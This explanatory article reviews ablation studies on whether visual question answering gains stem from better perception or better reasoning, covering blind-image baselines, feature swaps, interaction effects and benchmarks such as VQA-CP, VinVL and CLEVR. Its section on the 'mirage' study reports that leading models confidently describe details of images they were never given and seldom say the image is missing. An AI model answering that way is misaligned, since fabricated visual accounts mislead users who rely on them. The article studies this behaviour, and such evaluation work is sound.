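# Whether gains in visual question answering come from better perception or better reasoning: the ablation evidence

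## What do perception and reasoning mean in visual question answering, and how can an experiment separate them?

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a natural-language question about an image. For example, a system given a photograph of bananas and the question "Is the banana ripe enough to eat?" answers "yes" or "no". *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) gave the task its standard form with a dataset of about 760,000 questions on roughly 250,000 images. Ten people answered each question. A system's answer earns full credit if at least three of them gave the same answer, and one third of the credit for each person who gave it if fewer did.

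Scores have risen considerably since then. Anderson, He and colleagues (2017), in *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention for Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering*, won that year's VQA contest with 70.3% on the second version of the dataset. The best result on the same test had reached 84.03% when de Faria, Bastos and colleagues (2023) surveyed the field in *Visual Question Answering*.

Such a rise could have several causes. A newer system may detect that the bananas are yellow where an older one missed it. It may connect yellow skin with ripeness more reliably. Or it may have learned from its training data that "yes" is the more common answer to yes-or-no questions, in which case the photograph has little effect on its answer.

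Perception means extracting from the image the facts a question depends on, such as objects, colours, text, positions and counts. Reasoning means deriving the answer from those facts and the question. A system can also reach the right answer through a shortcut, a statistical regularity that lets it answer without using the image as intended. A final score combines the effects of all three, so researchers use ablations, experiments that remove, freeze or replace one part of a system to measure what that part contributes. How well an ablation can separate perception from reasoning depends on how the system is designed, and designs changed around 2021.

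### Two system designs

Most earlier VQA systems joined an object detector to a separate network that produced the answer. Anderson and colleagues used the detector Faster R-CNN, which learned object and attribute names from Visual Genome, a collection of 108,000 images with dense human annotations. The detector proposes boxes around likely objects in an image, keeps those whose labels it predicts with enough confidence, and outputs 2,048 numbers for each. The answering network receives these numbers, called visual features, but not the predicted labels, such as "yellow banana".

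The answering network turns the question into a vector $q$. It then computes a score for each region's features $v_i$ in the light of the question, rescales the scores into weights $\alpha_i$ that add up to one, and sums the regions:

$$\hat{v} = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i$$

For the banana question, useful weights would fall mostly on the banana regions. The network multiplies a transformed $\hat{v}$ by a transformed $q$, number by number, and a classifier scores each answer on a fixed list.

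In this design, the detector is trained on a separate dataset, so an experimenter can hold its features fixed and replace the answering network, or do the reverse. This division does not quite match the one between perception and reasoning. Choosing where in the image to look sounds like perception, but the weighting step that does it is part of the answering network.

Current systems are vision-language models (VLMs). A vision encoder turns the image into visual tokens, vectors that serve the same role as word pieces in text. A language model takes in the visual and text tokens and generates its answer one token at a time, often after a written chain of thought. The number of visual tokens is adjustable. *See, Think, Use* (Ding, Qi and colleagues, 2026) ran the open model Qwen3-VL-8B with at most 256 visual tokens per image at a low setting and between 1,024 and 2,560 at a high one.

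The old boundary between perception and reasoning has largely disappeared. In *Perception or Reasoning?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) write the image's contribution to a generated token as a weighted sum over visual tokens, similar to the formula above, except that the model recomputes the sum for every token it generates. The same layers therefore take up information from the image and work out the answer throughout the chain of thought.

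Researchers can still impose an order on perception and reasoning. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training*, have a model transcribe the image in full before it starts to reason. *Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?* (2026) uses an instruction that makes a model alternate between recognition blocks and thinking blocks, so perception need not finish before reasoning begins.

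Some researchers doubt that a clean order from perception to reasoning suits the task. The benchmark in *Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?* (2026) consists of everyday scenes in which perception and inference are "tightly coupled". According to *AVTR* (2026), VLMs take in images and text but reason almost entirely in text, which would make anything not put into words hard to reason about.

### Four meanings of "reasoning"

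Researchers who set out to isolate reasoning have not all been isolating the same thing.

*SQuINTing at VQA Models* (Selvaraju, Tendulkar and colleagues, 2020) treats reasoning as a property of the question. A perception question, such as "What color is the banana?", asks about the existence of things, their physical properties, spatial relations, visible text, simple activities or counts. It needs at most one step of inference and no common sense beyond what the image shows. A reasoning question combines such facts with prior knowledge or logic, as in the paper's example "Is the banana ripe enough to eat?"

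They note that earlier work counted spatial relations as reasoning, and they deliberately classify these relations as perception to keep visual understanding separate from knowledge. They do not sort questions by difficulty. They consider counting the round yellow objects to the right of the smallest square object to be complicated visual understanding, and arguably harder than judging the banana.

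In *Neuro-Symbolic Visual Reasoning*, Amizadeh, Palangi and colleagues (2020) define reasoning as the extent to which a model can answer a question despite imperfect visual perception. To measure it, they first run a logic program with no trainable parts of its own over the visual features. They call the questions this program gets right "easy" and attribute success on them to perception alone. The questions it gets wrong form the hard set, and a model's accuracy on that set is its reasoning score. A question that needs four logical steps can therefore be easy if the features contain the necessary facts.

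Kervadec, Jaunet and colleagues (2021), in *How Transferable are Reasoning Patterns in VQA?*, describe reasoning with a borrowed phrase, "algebraically manipulating words and visual objects to answer a new question", and then interpret it as the opposite of exploiting spurious biases in the training data. They measure it by accuracy on questions whose correct answer is rare for the question type, because a system that relies on common answers should fail on them. They admit they have no formal proof that success on these questions amounts to reasoning.

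Wu and colleagues measure how often a model reaches a correct solution when given the true content of the image as text. Their tasks are Sudoku and graph colouring (giving linked nodes different colours), where a short text can capture everything that matters in the picture. They rejected the more obvious measure, whether the reasoning is correct relative to the model's own transcription, because a model that miscopied a Sudoku grid into an easier puzzle and solved that would score well without reasoning any better.

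An example question from Amizadeh and colleagues, "What is behind the broken wooden chair?", shows how much these meanings differ. Suppose the features contain no information about the damage, the room has only one chair, and the system ignores "broken" and answers correctly.

Amizadeh and colleagues would call this reasoning, and they use a nearly identical example to illustrate it. Sorting by question type would label it a perception question however the system reached its answer, because it concerns objects, a property and a position. Kervadec and colleagues' measure would give the success weight only if the right answer is unusual for such questions, since a system could get a common answer such as "wall" by guessing. Under Wu and colleagues' measure, the success has no bearing on reasoning, because a system that receives the true scene as text is already told that the chair is broken.

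The disagreement affects how results are interpreted. Amizadeh and colleagues acknowledge that models recover answers on visually hard questions partly through language priors and real-world biases. A system could therefore raise its score on their hard set just by memorising common answers better, without improving on rare answers. Two research groups could then correctly reach opposite conclusions about whether reasoning had improved.

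All four definitions also leave out the case where a model extracts adequate information from an image but doesn't base its answer on it. Ding and colleagues split the process into seeing, thinking and using. In their example, a model looks at a picture of a pig that has been edited to change its number of legs. The model draws boxes that match the edit, but answers with the number of legs that pigs normally have. Its perception was adequate, and the counting needed hardly any reasoning.

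### Five interventions

Most of the evidence on where VQA gains come from uses one of five interventions.

- Withhold the image, or put a blank one in its place, and the accuracy that remains (the blind score) shows how much the wording of the questions and the model's stored knowledge can earn.
- Swap the visual features while keeping the answering network, for instance by feeding it the detector's objects instead of a uniform grid of image regions, and the change in score belongs to the vision side.
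- Supply perfect perception, by giving the system the true content of the scene, and the errors that remain cannot come from misreading the image.
- Swap the reasoner, by letting a stronger model answer from the weaker model's own account of the image, and the errors that disappear are those where the needed facts were present but the weaker model failed to draw the conclusion.
- Change what training can see, by training on true object labels or on no images at all, and a later test shows whether the system learned a different way of answering.

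Early on, Agrawal and colleagues included 50,000 clip-art scenes in their visual question answering dataset so that others could study high-level reasoning without parsing real photographs.

Each intervention tends to affect more than its target. Replacing an image with a text description also changes the kind of input, and some models handle the text worse. *What Makes a Gavagai?* (Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima, 2026) tested sixteen open VLMs on inferring from a few labelled pictures which attribute (an animal's shape, skin texture or markings) defines a made-up category. Two of the sixteen did worse with a perfect written list of the attributes than with the pictures, so for those models the list added a difficulty even as it removed the need to perceive the attributes.

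Swapping the reasoner has its own risk, because a description can contain reasoning. If the model that writes it knows that the question is about ripeness, it may write "ripe bananas", leaving the next model nothing to infer. Yang and colleagues therefore use question-blind descriptions, which a model writes without seeing the question, but these may omit a detail needed to answer it.

### Why the shares may not add up

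Even with perfect interventions, there may be no single answer to how much of a gain is due to reasoning. In a hypothetical case, an old system scores 50 on a benchmark, and its successor, which has a new vision part and a new reasoning part, scores 72. The experimenters test every combination of old and new parts.

| | Old reasoner | New reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Old vision | 50 | 54 |
| New vision | 60 | 72 |

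Replacing the old system's vision and reasoner raises its score from 50 to 72, but the share of that 22-point gain credited to each depends on which is replaced first. If the vision is replaced first, the score rises 10 points to 60, and the new reasoner adds the other 12. If the reasoner is replaced first, the score rises only 4 points to 54, and the new vision adds the other 18. Reasoning makes the larger contribution in the first order, while perception contributes more than four times as much as reasoning in the second.

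The cause is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one change depends on whether the other is already in place. Its size here is 72 − 60 − 54 + 50 = 8 points. Without it, the combined system would score 64 rather than 72.

Of 100 questions, 22 are newly answered correctly, and we assume for simplicity that no change breaks an answer that was right before. Some of the 22 need both improvements, because the old system misread the image and would have drawn the wrong conclusion even from a correct reading. Crediting such a question to either perception or reasoning is arbitrary, since neither improvement would have fixed it alone. Either improvement alone may fix other questions, because a better reasoner can sometimes work around a misreading. The interaction of 8 is the number of questions that need both improvements minus the number that either one alone would have fixed.

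There is reason to expect improvements in perception and reasoning to interact. Suppose that a system is right only when it both reads the facts correctly, with probability $p$, and derives the answer correctly, with probability $r$. Its score is then $p \times r$, so each improvement raises the score more once the other has been made. Wu and colleagues argue that the same holds in training, where better perception changes the outcome only when the reasoning that follows also succeeds.

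Ding and colleagues propose a stricter rule, in which performance is limited by the weaker of perception and reasoning, multiplied by how often the model uses what it has perceived. Under this rule, improving the stronger ability doesn't help until the weaker one catches up.

Averaging over the two orders gives perception 14 points and reasoning 8. This average is the Shapley value from game theory, and the shares always add up to the total gain. But splitting the joint part evenly is a convention, and the averages don't show that 8 of the 22 points appeared only when both parts were new.

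Ogata and colleagues report results for the open model Gemma 4 31B in which the order of correction determines whether perception or reasoning appears to matter more. The model scores 0.719 with its own reading of the attributes and its own reasoning, and 0.849 when given the true attributes. A logic program scores 0.793 when it reasons over the model's readings and 1.00 when it works from the true attributes. Correcting perception first adds 0.13, and then correcting reasoning adds 0.15. Correcting reasoning first adds 0.07, and then correcting perception adds 0.21.

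Ogata and colleagues find the larger gap in reasoning in their main analysis, which follows the first path, but in perception when they compare single fixes on the same model in a supplementary analysis. They also warn that a model that cannot reason will show almost no benefit from better perception, even if it constantly misreads images.

Interactions can also be negative. Ding and colleagues tested InternVL3.5-8B on questions about small objects in large images. More visual tokens raised accuracy from 52.9% to 69.6%, while a chain of thought alone lowered it to 48.7%. Using both gave 51.8%, so the chain of thought removed most of the benefit of the extra visual tokens.

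Yang and colleagues measure two kinds of headroom instead of dividing the total. They take the questions a model currently gets wrong and measure what share of those errors disappears when the model gets outside help with perception, and what share disappears when it gets help with reasoning. The same error can count toward both, so they warn against reading the result as a breakdown of the errors into two parts.

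## How much of a score can be earned without seeing the image?

Withholding the image is the simplest of the five interventions, and it lowered accuracy surprisingly little on the first large VQA dataset. In their 2015 paper, Agrawal and colleagues trained one network on questions and answers alone and a similar one that also received image features. The question-only network scored 50.4% on open-ended questions, compared with 57.8% for the one with images. Answering "yes" to every question would have scored 29.7%.

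Most of the gain from adding the image came from questions with varied answers, where the score rose from 30.0% to 43.1%. The image added about two points each on yes-or-no questions (78.4% to 80.5%) and questions that ask for a number.

People who could not see the image scored 40.8%, which was lower than the question-only network and well below the 83.3% scored by people who could see it. *Ask Your Neurons* (2015) also found that people guessing without the image did worse than a question-only model on DAQUAR, an earlier and smaller dataset. The people scored 7.86%, the best question-only model 17.15%, and the best model with images 19.43%. People guess from what they know about the world, while the networks had trained on many thousands of answers from the same dataset and could learn patterns in its answers.

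### Balanced pairs and shifted answers

Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) report in *Making the V in VQA Matter* that "tennis" is the right answer to 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is". A system that answers "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" scores 87% on those questions. "Yes" is so often right partly because the questioners were looking at the picture as they wrote, so they asked about a clock tower when there was one.

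The VQA v2 dataset addresses this by pairing questions with a second image that changes the answer. A worker saw the question, its answer and 24 images similar to the original, and picked one for which the question still made sense but the answer was different. Ten other people then answered the question for the new image. Workers found no suitable image for 22% of the questions, for example when they needed a banana that was not yellow. The dataset has about 1.1 million pairs of images and questions.

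A system that ignores the image gives the same answer to both pictures in a pair, so it gets at least one wrong. It can still get the other right and score 50%, so pairing limits the blind score without bringing it near zero. The blind score fell from 48.2% to 43.0%.

Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, made the common answers to each type of question differ between training and testing. They pooled the training and validation questions and grouped them by opening words and answer, so that "What color is the" with the answer "white" formed one group. Each group went entirely into training or entirely into the test. A system that learns to answer "white" to such questions will face test questions whose answer is "black" or some other colour. They called the new splits VQA-CP, for "changing priors". Nearly all the words in the test questions and answers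 still appeared in training.

| Dataset | Question only | Similar network with image | 2016 contest winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA v1 | 48.2% | 54.4% | 61.0% |
| VQA v2 | 43.0% | 51.6% | 59.7% |
| VQA-CP v2 | 16.0% | 19.7% | 36.3% |

The simple network with images scored 32 points lower on VQA-CP v2 than on VQA v2, a larger drop than the question-only network's. On yes-or-no questions it scored 34.3%, while random guessing would score about 50%. It had learned which answer to expect and kept giving it even when the image contradicted it. This is much better evidence that a model with images neglects them than a high question-only score is, because this network had the image available.

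The contest winner's score fell less, and its lead over the question-only network grew from 17 points to 20. But VQA-CP is a harsh test because its test set reverses a pattern in the training data, so a low score can come from learning that pattern well as much as from poor perception.

### Why ordinary training tolerates blindness

Models usually learn by raising the probability they give to the correct answer. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, work out how much this objective penalises a model for ignoring the image. Write $A$ for the answer, $Q$ for the question and $V$ for the image, and $H$ for the average uncertainty that remains, in bits. The best possible model that sees the image has a loss of $H(A \mid Q, V)$, and the best possible blind model has a loss of $H(A \mid Q)$. The difference is the information that the image adds once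 the question is known:

$$H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V) = I(A; V \mid Q)$$

Goyal and colleagues found that 98% of the questions beginning "Is there a clock" in the first VQA dataset have the answer "yes". This leaves about 0.14 bits of uncertainty about the answer, compared with 1 bit if "yes" and "no" were equally common. A model that reads every image perfectly can therefore improve its average loss on these questions by at most 0.14 bits over the best model that doesn't use the image.

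This result compares two ideal models and doesn't determine which one a real trained model will resemble. Ahmed and colleagues tested five commercial models on questions from ten domains, including chest radiographs, documents and video frames. For 46.1% of the questions, at least one of the five answered correctly without the image. That figure is higher than a single model's blind score would be, because a question counts if any of the five gets it right. Adding the image raised accuracy by 1.2 to 77.3 points, depending on the domain.

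### The mirage score

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) measured blind scores for four leading models of late 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. The three general benchmarks were MMMU-Pro, which has college-level questions, and the video benchmarks Video-MMMU and Video-MME. The three medical ones were VQA-RAD for radiology, MicroVQA for microscopy and MedXpertQA-MM for clinical questions. Each model received the same prompts with and without the images, and was not told when an image was missing.

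The models seldom objected. On a separate set of 200 questions about images that did not exist, they confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro, asked to estimate the size of a crowd, counted ninety-eight people. Asadi and colleagues call this behaviour a mirage, and define a mirage score:

$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without the image}}{\text{accuracy with the image}} \times 100\%$$

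On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy when the images were removed. The figure ranged from 60% to 99% across benchmarks, with the medical benchmarks at the upper end.

In most of the cases that can be recomputed, models scored more points without images than they gained when images were added. Asadi and colleagues also report this for every model on every benchmark, but their own counts include two exceptions, both for Gemini 3 Pro. On MedXpertQA-MM, it answered 758 of the 2,000 questions correctly without images (37.9%) and 77.8% with them, a gain of 39.9 points. On MicroVQA, it scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points with them.

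Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small text-only language model with about 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a multiple-choice benchmark on chest X-rays, with the images removed. On a held-out test set, it beat every leading multimodal model, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Qwen2.5-3B came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have memorised the test questions before this training.

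This shows that anyone who has studied enough ReXVQA questions can get many answers from the wording alone. It doesn't show that the larger models earned their points this way, because they, like the radiologists, had not had this training. In 2015, a question-only network similarly outscored people who answered without seeing the image, but the new result is much easier to misread.

A model's score without the image also depends on whether it is told that the image is missing. Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 without images, with and without an instruction saying that the image had been removed and that it should take its best guess. The instruction lowered its accuracy on all three benchmarks (MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro). Across the 30 subjects of MMMU-Pro, it did better without the instruction in 23, worse in 5 and equally well in 2. They suggest that a model that behaves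 as if it had an image draws on patterns it does not use when it is openly guessing. They did not test that mechanism, and the model may just have become more cautious. Either way, removing the questions that a model answers correctly when told to guess will leave in some that it can answer when the image is removed without warning.

### Correcting for lucky guesses

The mirage score gives credit for luck. The VQA-RAD questions in this study were all yes-or-no, so tossing a coin earns about 50%. If a model scored 70% with the images and tossed a coin without them, its mirage score would be 71%, although it knew nothing without the image. A correction is easy to derive. Suppose that a model knows the answers to a share $k$ of the questions and picks at random on the others, where it succeeds with probability $c$. Its accuracy is then

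$$a = k + (1 - k)\,c, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = \frac{a - c}{1 - c}$$

Dividing the $k$ of the blind run by the $k$ of the run with images cancels $1 - c$ and leaves the ratio that Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, call chance-corrected blind retention:

$$\rho_{\text{blind}} = \frac{a_{\text{blind}} - c}{a_{\text{image}} - c}$$

They set $c$ to the average of $1/(\text{number of options})$ for multiple-choice questions and to zero for free-form answers. The figures below are for the open model Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

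| Benchmark | With image | Without image | Chance | Raw ratio | Corrected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLINK (multiple choice) | 49.3% | 40.9% | 37.7% | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| MathVerse (multiple choice) | 46.5% | 39.4% | 26.0% | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| MMStar (multiple choice) | 55.4% | 26.1% | 26.9% | 0.47 | −0.03 |
| MathVista (multiple choice) | 72.5% | 51.2% | 33.2% | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| MathVista (free-form) | 50.4% | 11.5% | 0% | 0.23 | 0.23 |

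BLINK, a test of basic visual judgements, and MathVerse, a set of mathematical problems with diagrams, have almost the same raw ratio of blind score to score with images, but they differ once chance is subtracted. On BLINK, the blind model beat chance by 40.9 − 37.7 = 3.2 points and the model with images beat it by 49.3 − 37.7 = 11.6, a ratio of 3.2 / 11.6 ≈ 0.28 (0.27 from unrounded figures). On MathVerse, the ratio is 13.4 / 20.5 ≈ 0.65 (0.66 from unrounded figures). Nearly all of the blind score on BLINK was luck, whereas on MathVerse the model could work out a good part of the answers from the text.

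The same correction lowers the Gemini models' ratios on MedXpertQA-MM, where questions have five options and chance is 20%. Gemini 3 Pro's ratio drops from 0.49 to 17.9 / 57.8 ≈ 0.31. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 49.2% without images and 65.9% with them, and its ratio drops from 0.75 to 0.64.

The corrected ratio becomes unstable when the model barely beats chance with the image. Ye and colleagues got −2.4 for the open model InternVL3-9B on one set of multiple-choice questions, where it beat chance by only 2.6 points with the images. The ratio can also depend heavily on the chance level chosen. On HallusionBench, a test of yes-or-no questions, it is 0.79 if one treats the answers as free-form and −0.26 if one sets chance at a half. The correction also doesn't remove all luck, because a model that can rule out two of four options is more likely to guess correctly than $c$ implies.

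### Blind scores of current models

The newest models still answer many questions correctly without the image, even when the questions were chosen to prevent it. For *Science Edge Evaluation*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,116 questions about laboratory evidence such as spectra, gels and microscope images, and removed or revised any that they found answerable from the text alone. They tested 28 models with and without the images, including Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Average accuracy was 35.5% with images and 21.0% without. The ratio of the two, uncorrected for chance, is 0.59, near the bottom of the range that Asadi and colleagues reported across benchmarks. Part of the 21.0% must be luck, but the questions mix multiple choice with numbers and short answers, so no single chance level fits them. Only 9.2% of the replies given without images mentioned that an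 image was missing, although the prompt did ask for an answer.

How much a model can score without the image depends heavily on the benchmark. Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reasoning*, tested eight open models of 1 to 30 billion parameters on nine benchmarks. On MMMU, the models averaged 46.5% with the image and 42.7% without it. On RefCOCO, where the model must describe a marked region of a photograph, accuracy fell from 73.5% to 1.6%. *How Much Vision Does Multimodal Reasoning Need?* reports that Qwen3-8B, a text-only model, scored 46.2% on MMMU without any visual training. It scored 31% on a sample from MMMU's successor, MMMU-Pro, whose designers had filtered out questions that text-only models could solve, and 1% on ChartQA, which asks about charts.

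Answer format explains part of these differences. In the table above, a blind model scores 51.2% on MathVista questions with answer options and 11.5% on those without. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026) collected 540 images from 21 public benchmarks and tested six open models on the original questions. The models answered 40–69% correctly with the image and 5–9% without it. The study did not run this control on the commercial models, which may answer more of the questions from prior knowledge.

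On the 960 questions in *HumanVQA* (2026), the models' accuracy ranged from 49% to 60% without the image and from 57% to 94% with it. Most of the difference between good and poor models on that benchmark therefore depends on the image.

### What a high blind score leaves open

A high blind score shows that a system can earn many of a benchmark's points without seeing the images, but it doesn't show how the system answers when it has them. Suppose a model scores 40% without images and 60% with them. The images may have corrected 20 wrong answers in every 100 and changed nothing else. At the other extreme, the model may now miss all 40 questions it got right without images and correctly answer the 60 it missed. Comparing the two runs question by question shows which of these happened. But even when a model says a banana is yellow in both runs, it may have used the image in the second.

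In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) called an answer "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image. They trained simple classifiers to recognise such answers from the internal activity of two open models while the image was present. A linear classifier that judged one answer at a time was right 57–75% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark. One that compared two matched answers was right 71–97% of the time.

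They hypothesize that mirages come in two kinds, in which the model either answers from the question's wording or builds an internal representation of an image it wasn't given. Cleaning up the questions would then help only with the first kind. Their label also counts a model as having a mirage when it uses the image properly but happens to give an answer worded like the one it gives without the image.

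Some correct blind answers come from reasoning rather than shortcuts. A clinical question may describe the patient's symptoms and test results in words, and working out a diagnosis from them is reasoning. Blind accuracy counts these answers together with those that come from remembered facts, leaked test questions and patterns in the options. A gain in blind accuracy cannot come from better perception, but it doesn't necessarily come from better reasoning either.

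Accuracy without the image matters most when a new model has a larger language part than the old one. Fu and colleagues found that, within each family of models, the share of accuracy that depended on the image declined as the models grew, from 73–74% for the smallest to 68–70% for the 30-billion-parameter ones. They think larger language models already know more of the answers. The drop is modest, and the percentages are averages over nine very different benchmarks, not corrected for chance.

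A newer model can also improve while its blind score falls. On MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 68.0% with images and 49.6% without, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 81.0% and 44.6%. The newer model also scored higher with images and lower without them on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM. Better blind guessing is therefore a poor explanation for the 13-point gain on MMMU-Pro. Gemini 3 Pro's blind score may have fallen only because it declined to answer more often without an image, not because it was less able to guess. Withholding the images cannot show whether it read them better or reasoned better about what it read.

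## Did better visual features or better answering networks drive the gains of 2015 to 2021?

Detector-based systems keep vision and answering in separate modules, so researchers can replace one and keep the other. Several groups did this between 2015 and 2021. Their results are dated, because leading systems no longer rely on object detectors and models have nearly solved the main synthetic dataset of those years. But the older designs allowed a cleaner test than current ones do, and the results show how much the answer to whether vision or answering drove the gains depends on the choice of images and baseline.

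### How a feature swap works

In a feature swap, experimenters train the same answering network design on visual features from two different sources and attribute the difference in accuracy to the features. They train the weights from scratch for each source, because weights learned on one detector's features don't work with another's. They keep the features frozen, so training changes only the answering network.

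Equal scores don't prove that two sets of visual features hold the same information, because the answering network may be unable to use the difference. A difference in scores can have several causes, because swapping one set of features for another usually changes the size of the vision model, its training data, the image resolution and the way the model divides images into regions, all at once.

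### Regions and grids

Alongside their 2017 contest entry, Anderson and colleagues tested the same answering network with visual features from two sources. The baseline features came from ResNet-200, an image classifier trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs, which describes a picture as a uniform grid. The answering network scored 59.4% on the VQA v2 validation set with the best of three grid sizes, and 63.2% with features from their object detector. The gain was largest on questions about numbers (37.7% to 42.8%) and smallest on yes-or-no questions (77.6% to 80.3%). It didn't come from using a deeper network to extract the features, since the classifier had almost twice as many convolutional layers as the detector.

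*In Defense of Grid Features for Visual Question Answering* (Jiang, Misra and colleagues, 2020) tested the natural explanation, that the network could now attend to whole objects instead of arbitrary squares. The researchers took the same kind of detector, removed the steps that select regions, and read a plain grid from the same layer. Region features scored 64.29% on their part of the validation set, and the grid scored 63.64%. They then retrained the detector to summarise each region in a single vector. This made it worse at finding objects (its average precision fell from 4.07 to 2.90), but the grid features now scored 64.37%.

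So the boxes contributed almost nothing. An ordinary ImageNet grid still scored only 60.76%, 3.6 points below the detector's features. Jiang and colleagues traced that gap to the detector's training on Visual Genome's object and attribute labels and to its larger input images.

| Grid features from a model trained on | 448×448 images | 600×1000 images |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet categories | 60.76% | 61.52% |
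| Visual Genome objects and attributes | 63.24% | 64.37% |

The training labels added 2.5 to 2.9 points of accuracy and the larger images 0.8 to 1.1. When Jiang and colleagues trained without attributes such as colours and materials, accuracy fell to about the level of a detector that had learned only the 80 object categories of the COCO dataset (62.46%). The number of images helped less. A model trained on 92 million loosely tagged photographs scored 62.72%, below the detector trained on about 103,000 densely labelled ones.

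This is good evidence that better perception raised scores, and that the improvement came from recognising what things are rather than locating them. But the same study also shows a large gain from the answering network. Jiang and colleagues fed features from a larger detector to two contest-winning answering networks, Pythia from 2018 and MCAN from 2019.

| | Pythia | MCAN |
|---|---|---|
| Region features | 68.21% | 72.01% |
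| Grid features | 67.76% | 72.59% |

Switching from Pythia to MCAN added 3.8 points with region features and 4.8 with grid features, at least as much as Anderson and colleagues gained by replacing the classifier with a detector. Some of MCAN's gain may come from its training data rather than its design, because it also trained on questions from Visual Genome.

### The VinVL table

By 2020 most groups were reusing the 2017 detector unchanged and working on the answering network. They had adopted the Transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, and pre-trained it on image-text pairs before teaching it to answer questions. In *VinVL*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) instead trained a larger detector on four datasets, totaling about 2.5 million images, to recognize 1,848 object categories and 524 attributes.

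VinVL attributes 95% of its improvement over OSCAR to its new visual features. OSCAR, an earlier pre-trained system that used the 2017 detector, scored 72.38% on VinVL's validation sample. Switching to VinVL's own pre-training method, OSCAR+, raised the score to 72.46%, and then switching to the new detector raised it to 74.90%. The two pre-training methods perform almost identically on VQA, so the answering side could contribute little to the gain.

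The same experiment includes networks with no image-text pre-training at all, which allows a proper two-by-two comparison.

| | No image-text pre-training | OSCAR+ pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 detector | 68.52% | 72.46% |
| VinVL detector | 71.34% | 74.90% |

The total gain is 6.38 points. The new detector adds 2.82 points without pre-training and 2.44 with it, while pre-training adds 3.94 points with the old detector and 3.56 with the new one. Averaged over the two orders, the detector accounts for 2.63 points (41%) and pre-training for 3.75 (59%). The interaction is only −0.38 points, and it may be partly noise, since scores varied by up to 0.17 points between training runs. Zhang and colleagues reasonably call the two gains additive.

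Both percentages are correct, but they are measured against different baselines. Vision accounts for nearly all of what VinVL added to OSCAR, but for less than half of the gain over a network without pre-training.

Amizadeh and colleagues wrote in 2020 that recent advances came mainly from perception rather than reasoning. The VinVL table doesn't refute this, because pre-training an answering network isn't the same as improving its reasoning. OSCAR+ learned from 8.85 million text-image examples, mostly captions and image tags, but also questions and answers from VQA training sets. Much of what a network learns from captions and tags is which words go with which image regions, and that is arguably perception carried out inside the answering network.

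Zhang and colleagues ran two smaller experiments to test what made the detector better. In the first, training on the four datasets added 0.53 points on VQA for a small vision model and 2.24 for a large one, so model size and the amount of data helped mostly in combination. The second separated the choice of boxes from the features computed inside them. Starting from the 2017 detector, better boxes alone added 0.53 points and better features alone added 1.73, which agrees with Jiang and colleagues' finding that the location of the boxes matters less than their content.

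One experiment used boxes that human annotators had drawn around the 80 COCO object types. With features from the 2017 detector, these boxes gave 63.81%, compared with 68.52% for the detector's own imperfect boxes. The human boxes are accurate, but they leave out things that questions ask about, such as sky, water and mountains. More accurate perception can therefore lower a score if it covers too little of the image.

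### CLEVR, where the features stayed the same

A dataset of computer-generated scenes produced the opposite pattern. *CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) contains 100,000 rendered images and about a million generated questions about them. Each scene holds three to ten objects, which come in three shapes, two sizes, two materials and eight colours. Johnson and colleagues chose simple shapes to make recognition easy, so that the dataset would test reasoning.

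Every question comes with a program that computes its answer from the true list of objects. For "How many red things are there?", the program takes all the objects, keeps the red ones and counts them. Harder questions chain many such steps, such as finding the big sphere, then a brown metal object to its left, then a cylinder to the left of that, and giving the cylinder's size. The generator also balanced the answers to limit guessing, and a network given only the questions scored 46.8%.

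| System | Visual input | Program labels in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked attention | Frozen ResNet-101 features | No | 73.2% |
| End-to-end module network | Frozen ResNet-101 features | Yes | 83.7% |
| Program generator with execution engine | Frozen ResNet-101 features | Yes | 96.9% |
| FiLM | Frozen ResNet-101 features | No | 97.7% |
| FiLM | Trained from raw pixels | No | 97.6% |
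| MAC | Frozen ResNet-101 features | No | 98.9% |
| NS-VQA | Its own scene parser | Yes (270 programs) | 99.8% |

From stacked attention to MAC, accuracy rose by almost 26 points on the same frozen features, which come from an ImageNet classifier that was not trained on CLEVR scenes. FiLM and MAC add one or two small trainable layers on top of these features, but the visual information available to both models is the same. *FiLM* (Perez, Strub and colleagues, 2017) reports that Relation Networks, a strong competitor at 95.5%, learned from raw pixels instead.

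FiLM itself is a simple mechanism. A network reads the question and outputs two numbers, $\gamma_c$ and $\beta_c$, for each channel $c$ of the image features $F_c$. The system then rescales and shifts that channel:

$$F_c \rightarrow \gamma_c F_c + \beta_c$$

This lets the question amplify or shut off whatever the channel responds to, and FiLM does so in four successive blocks. The two FiLM rows in the table also compare visual features, since Perez and colleagues replaced the pre-trained features with those from a small vision network trained from scratch. The overall difference was 0.1 points.

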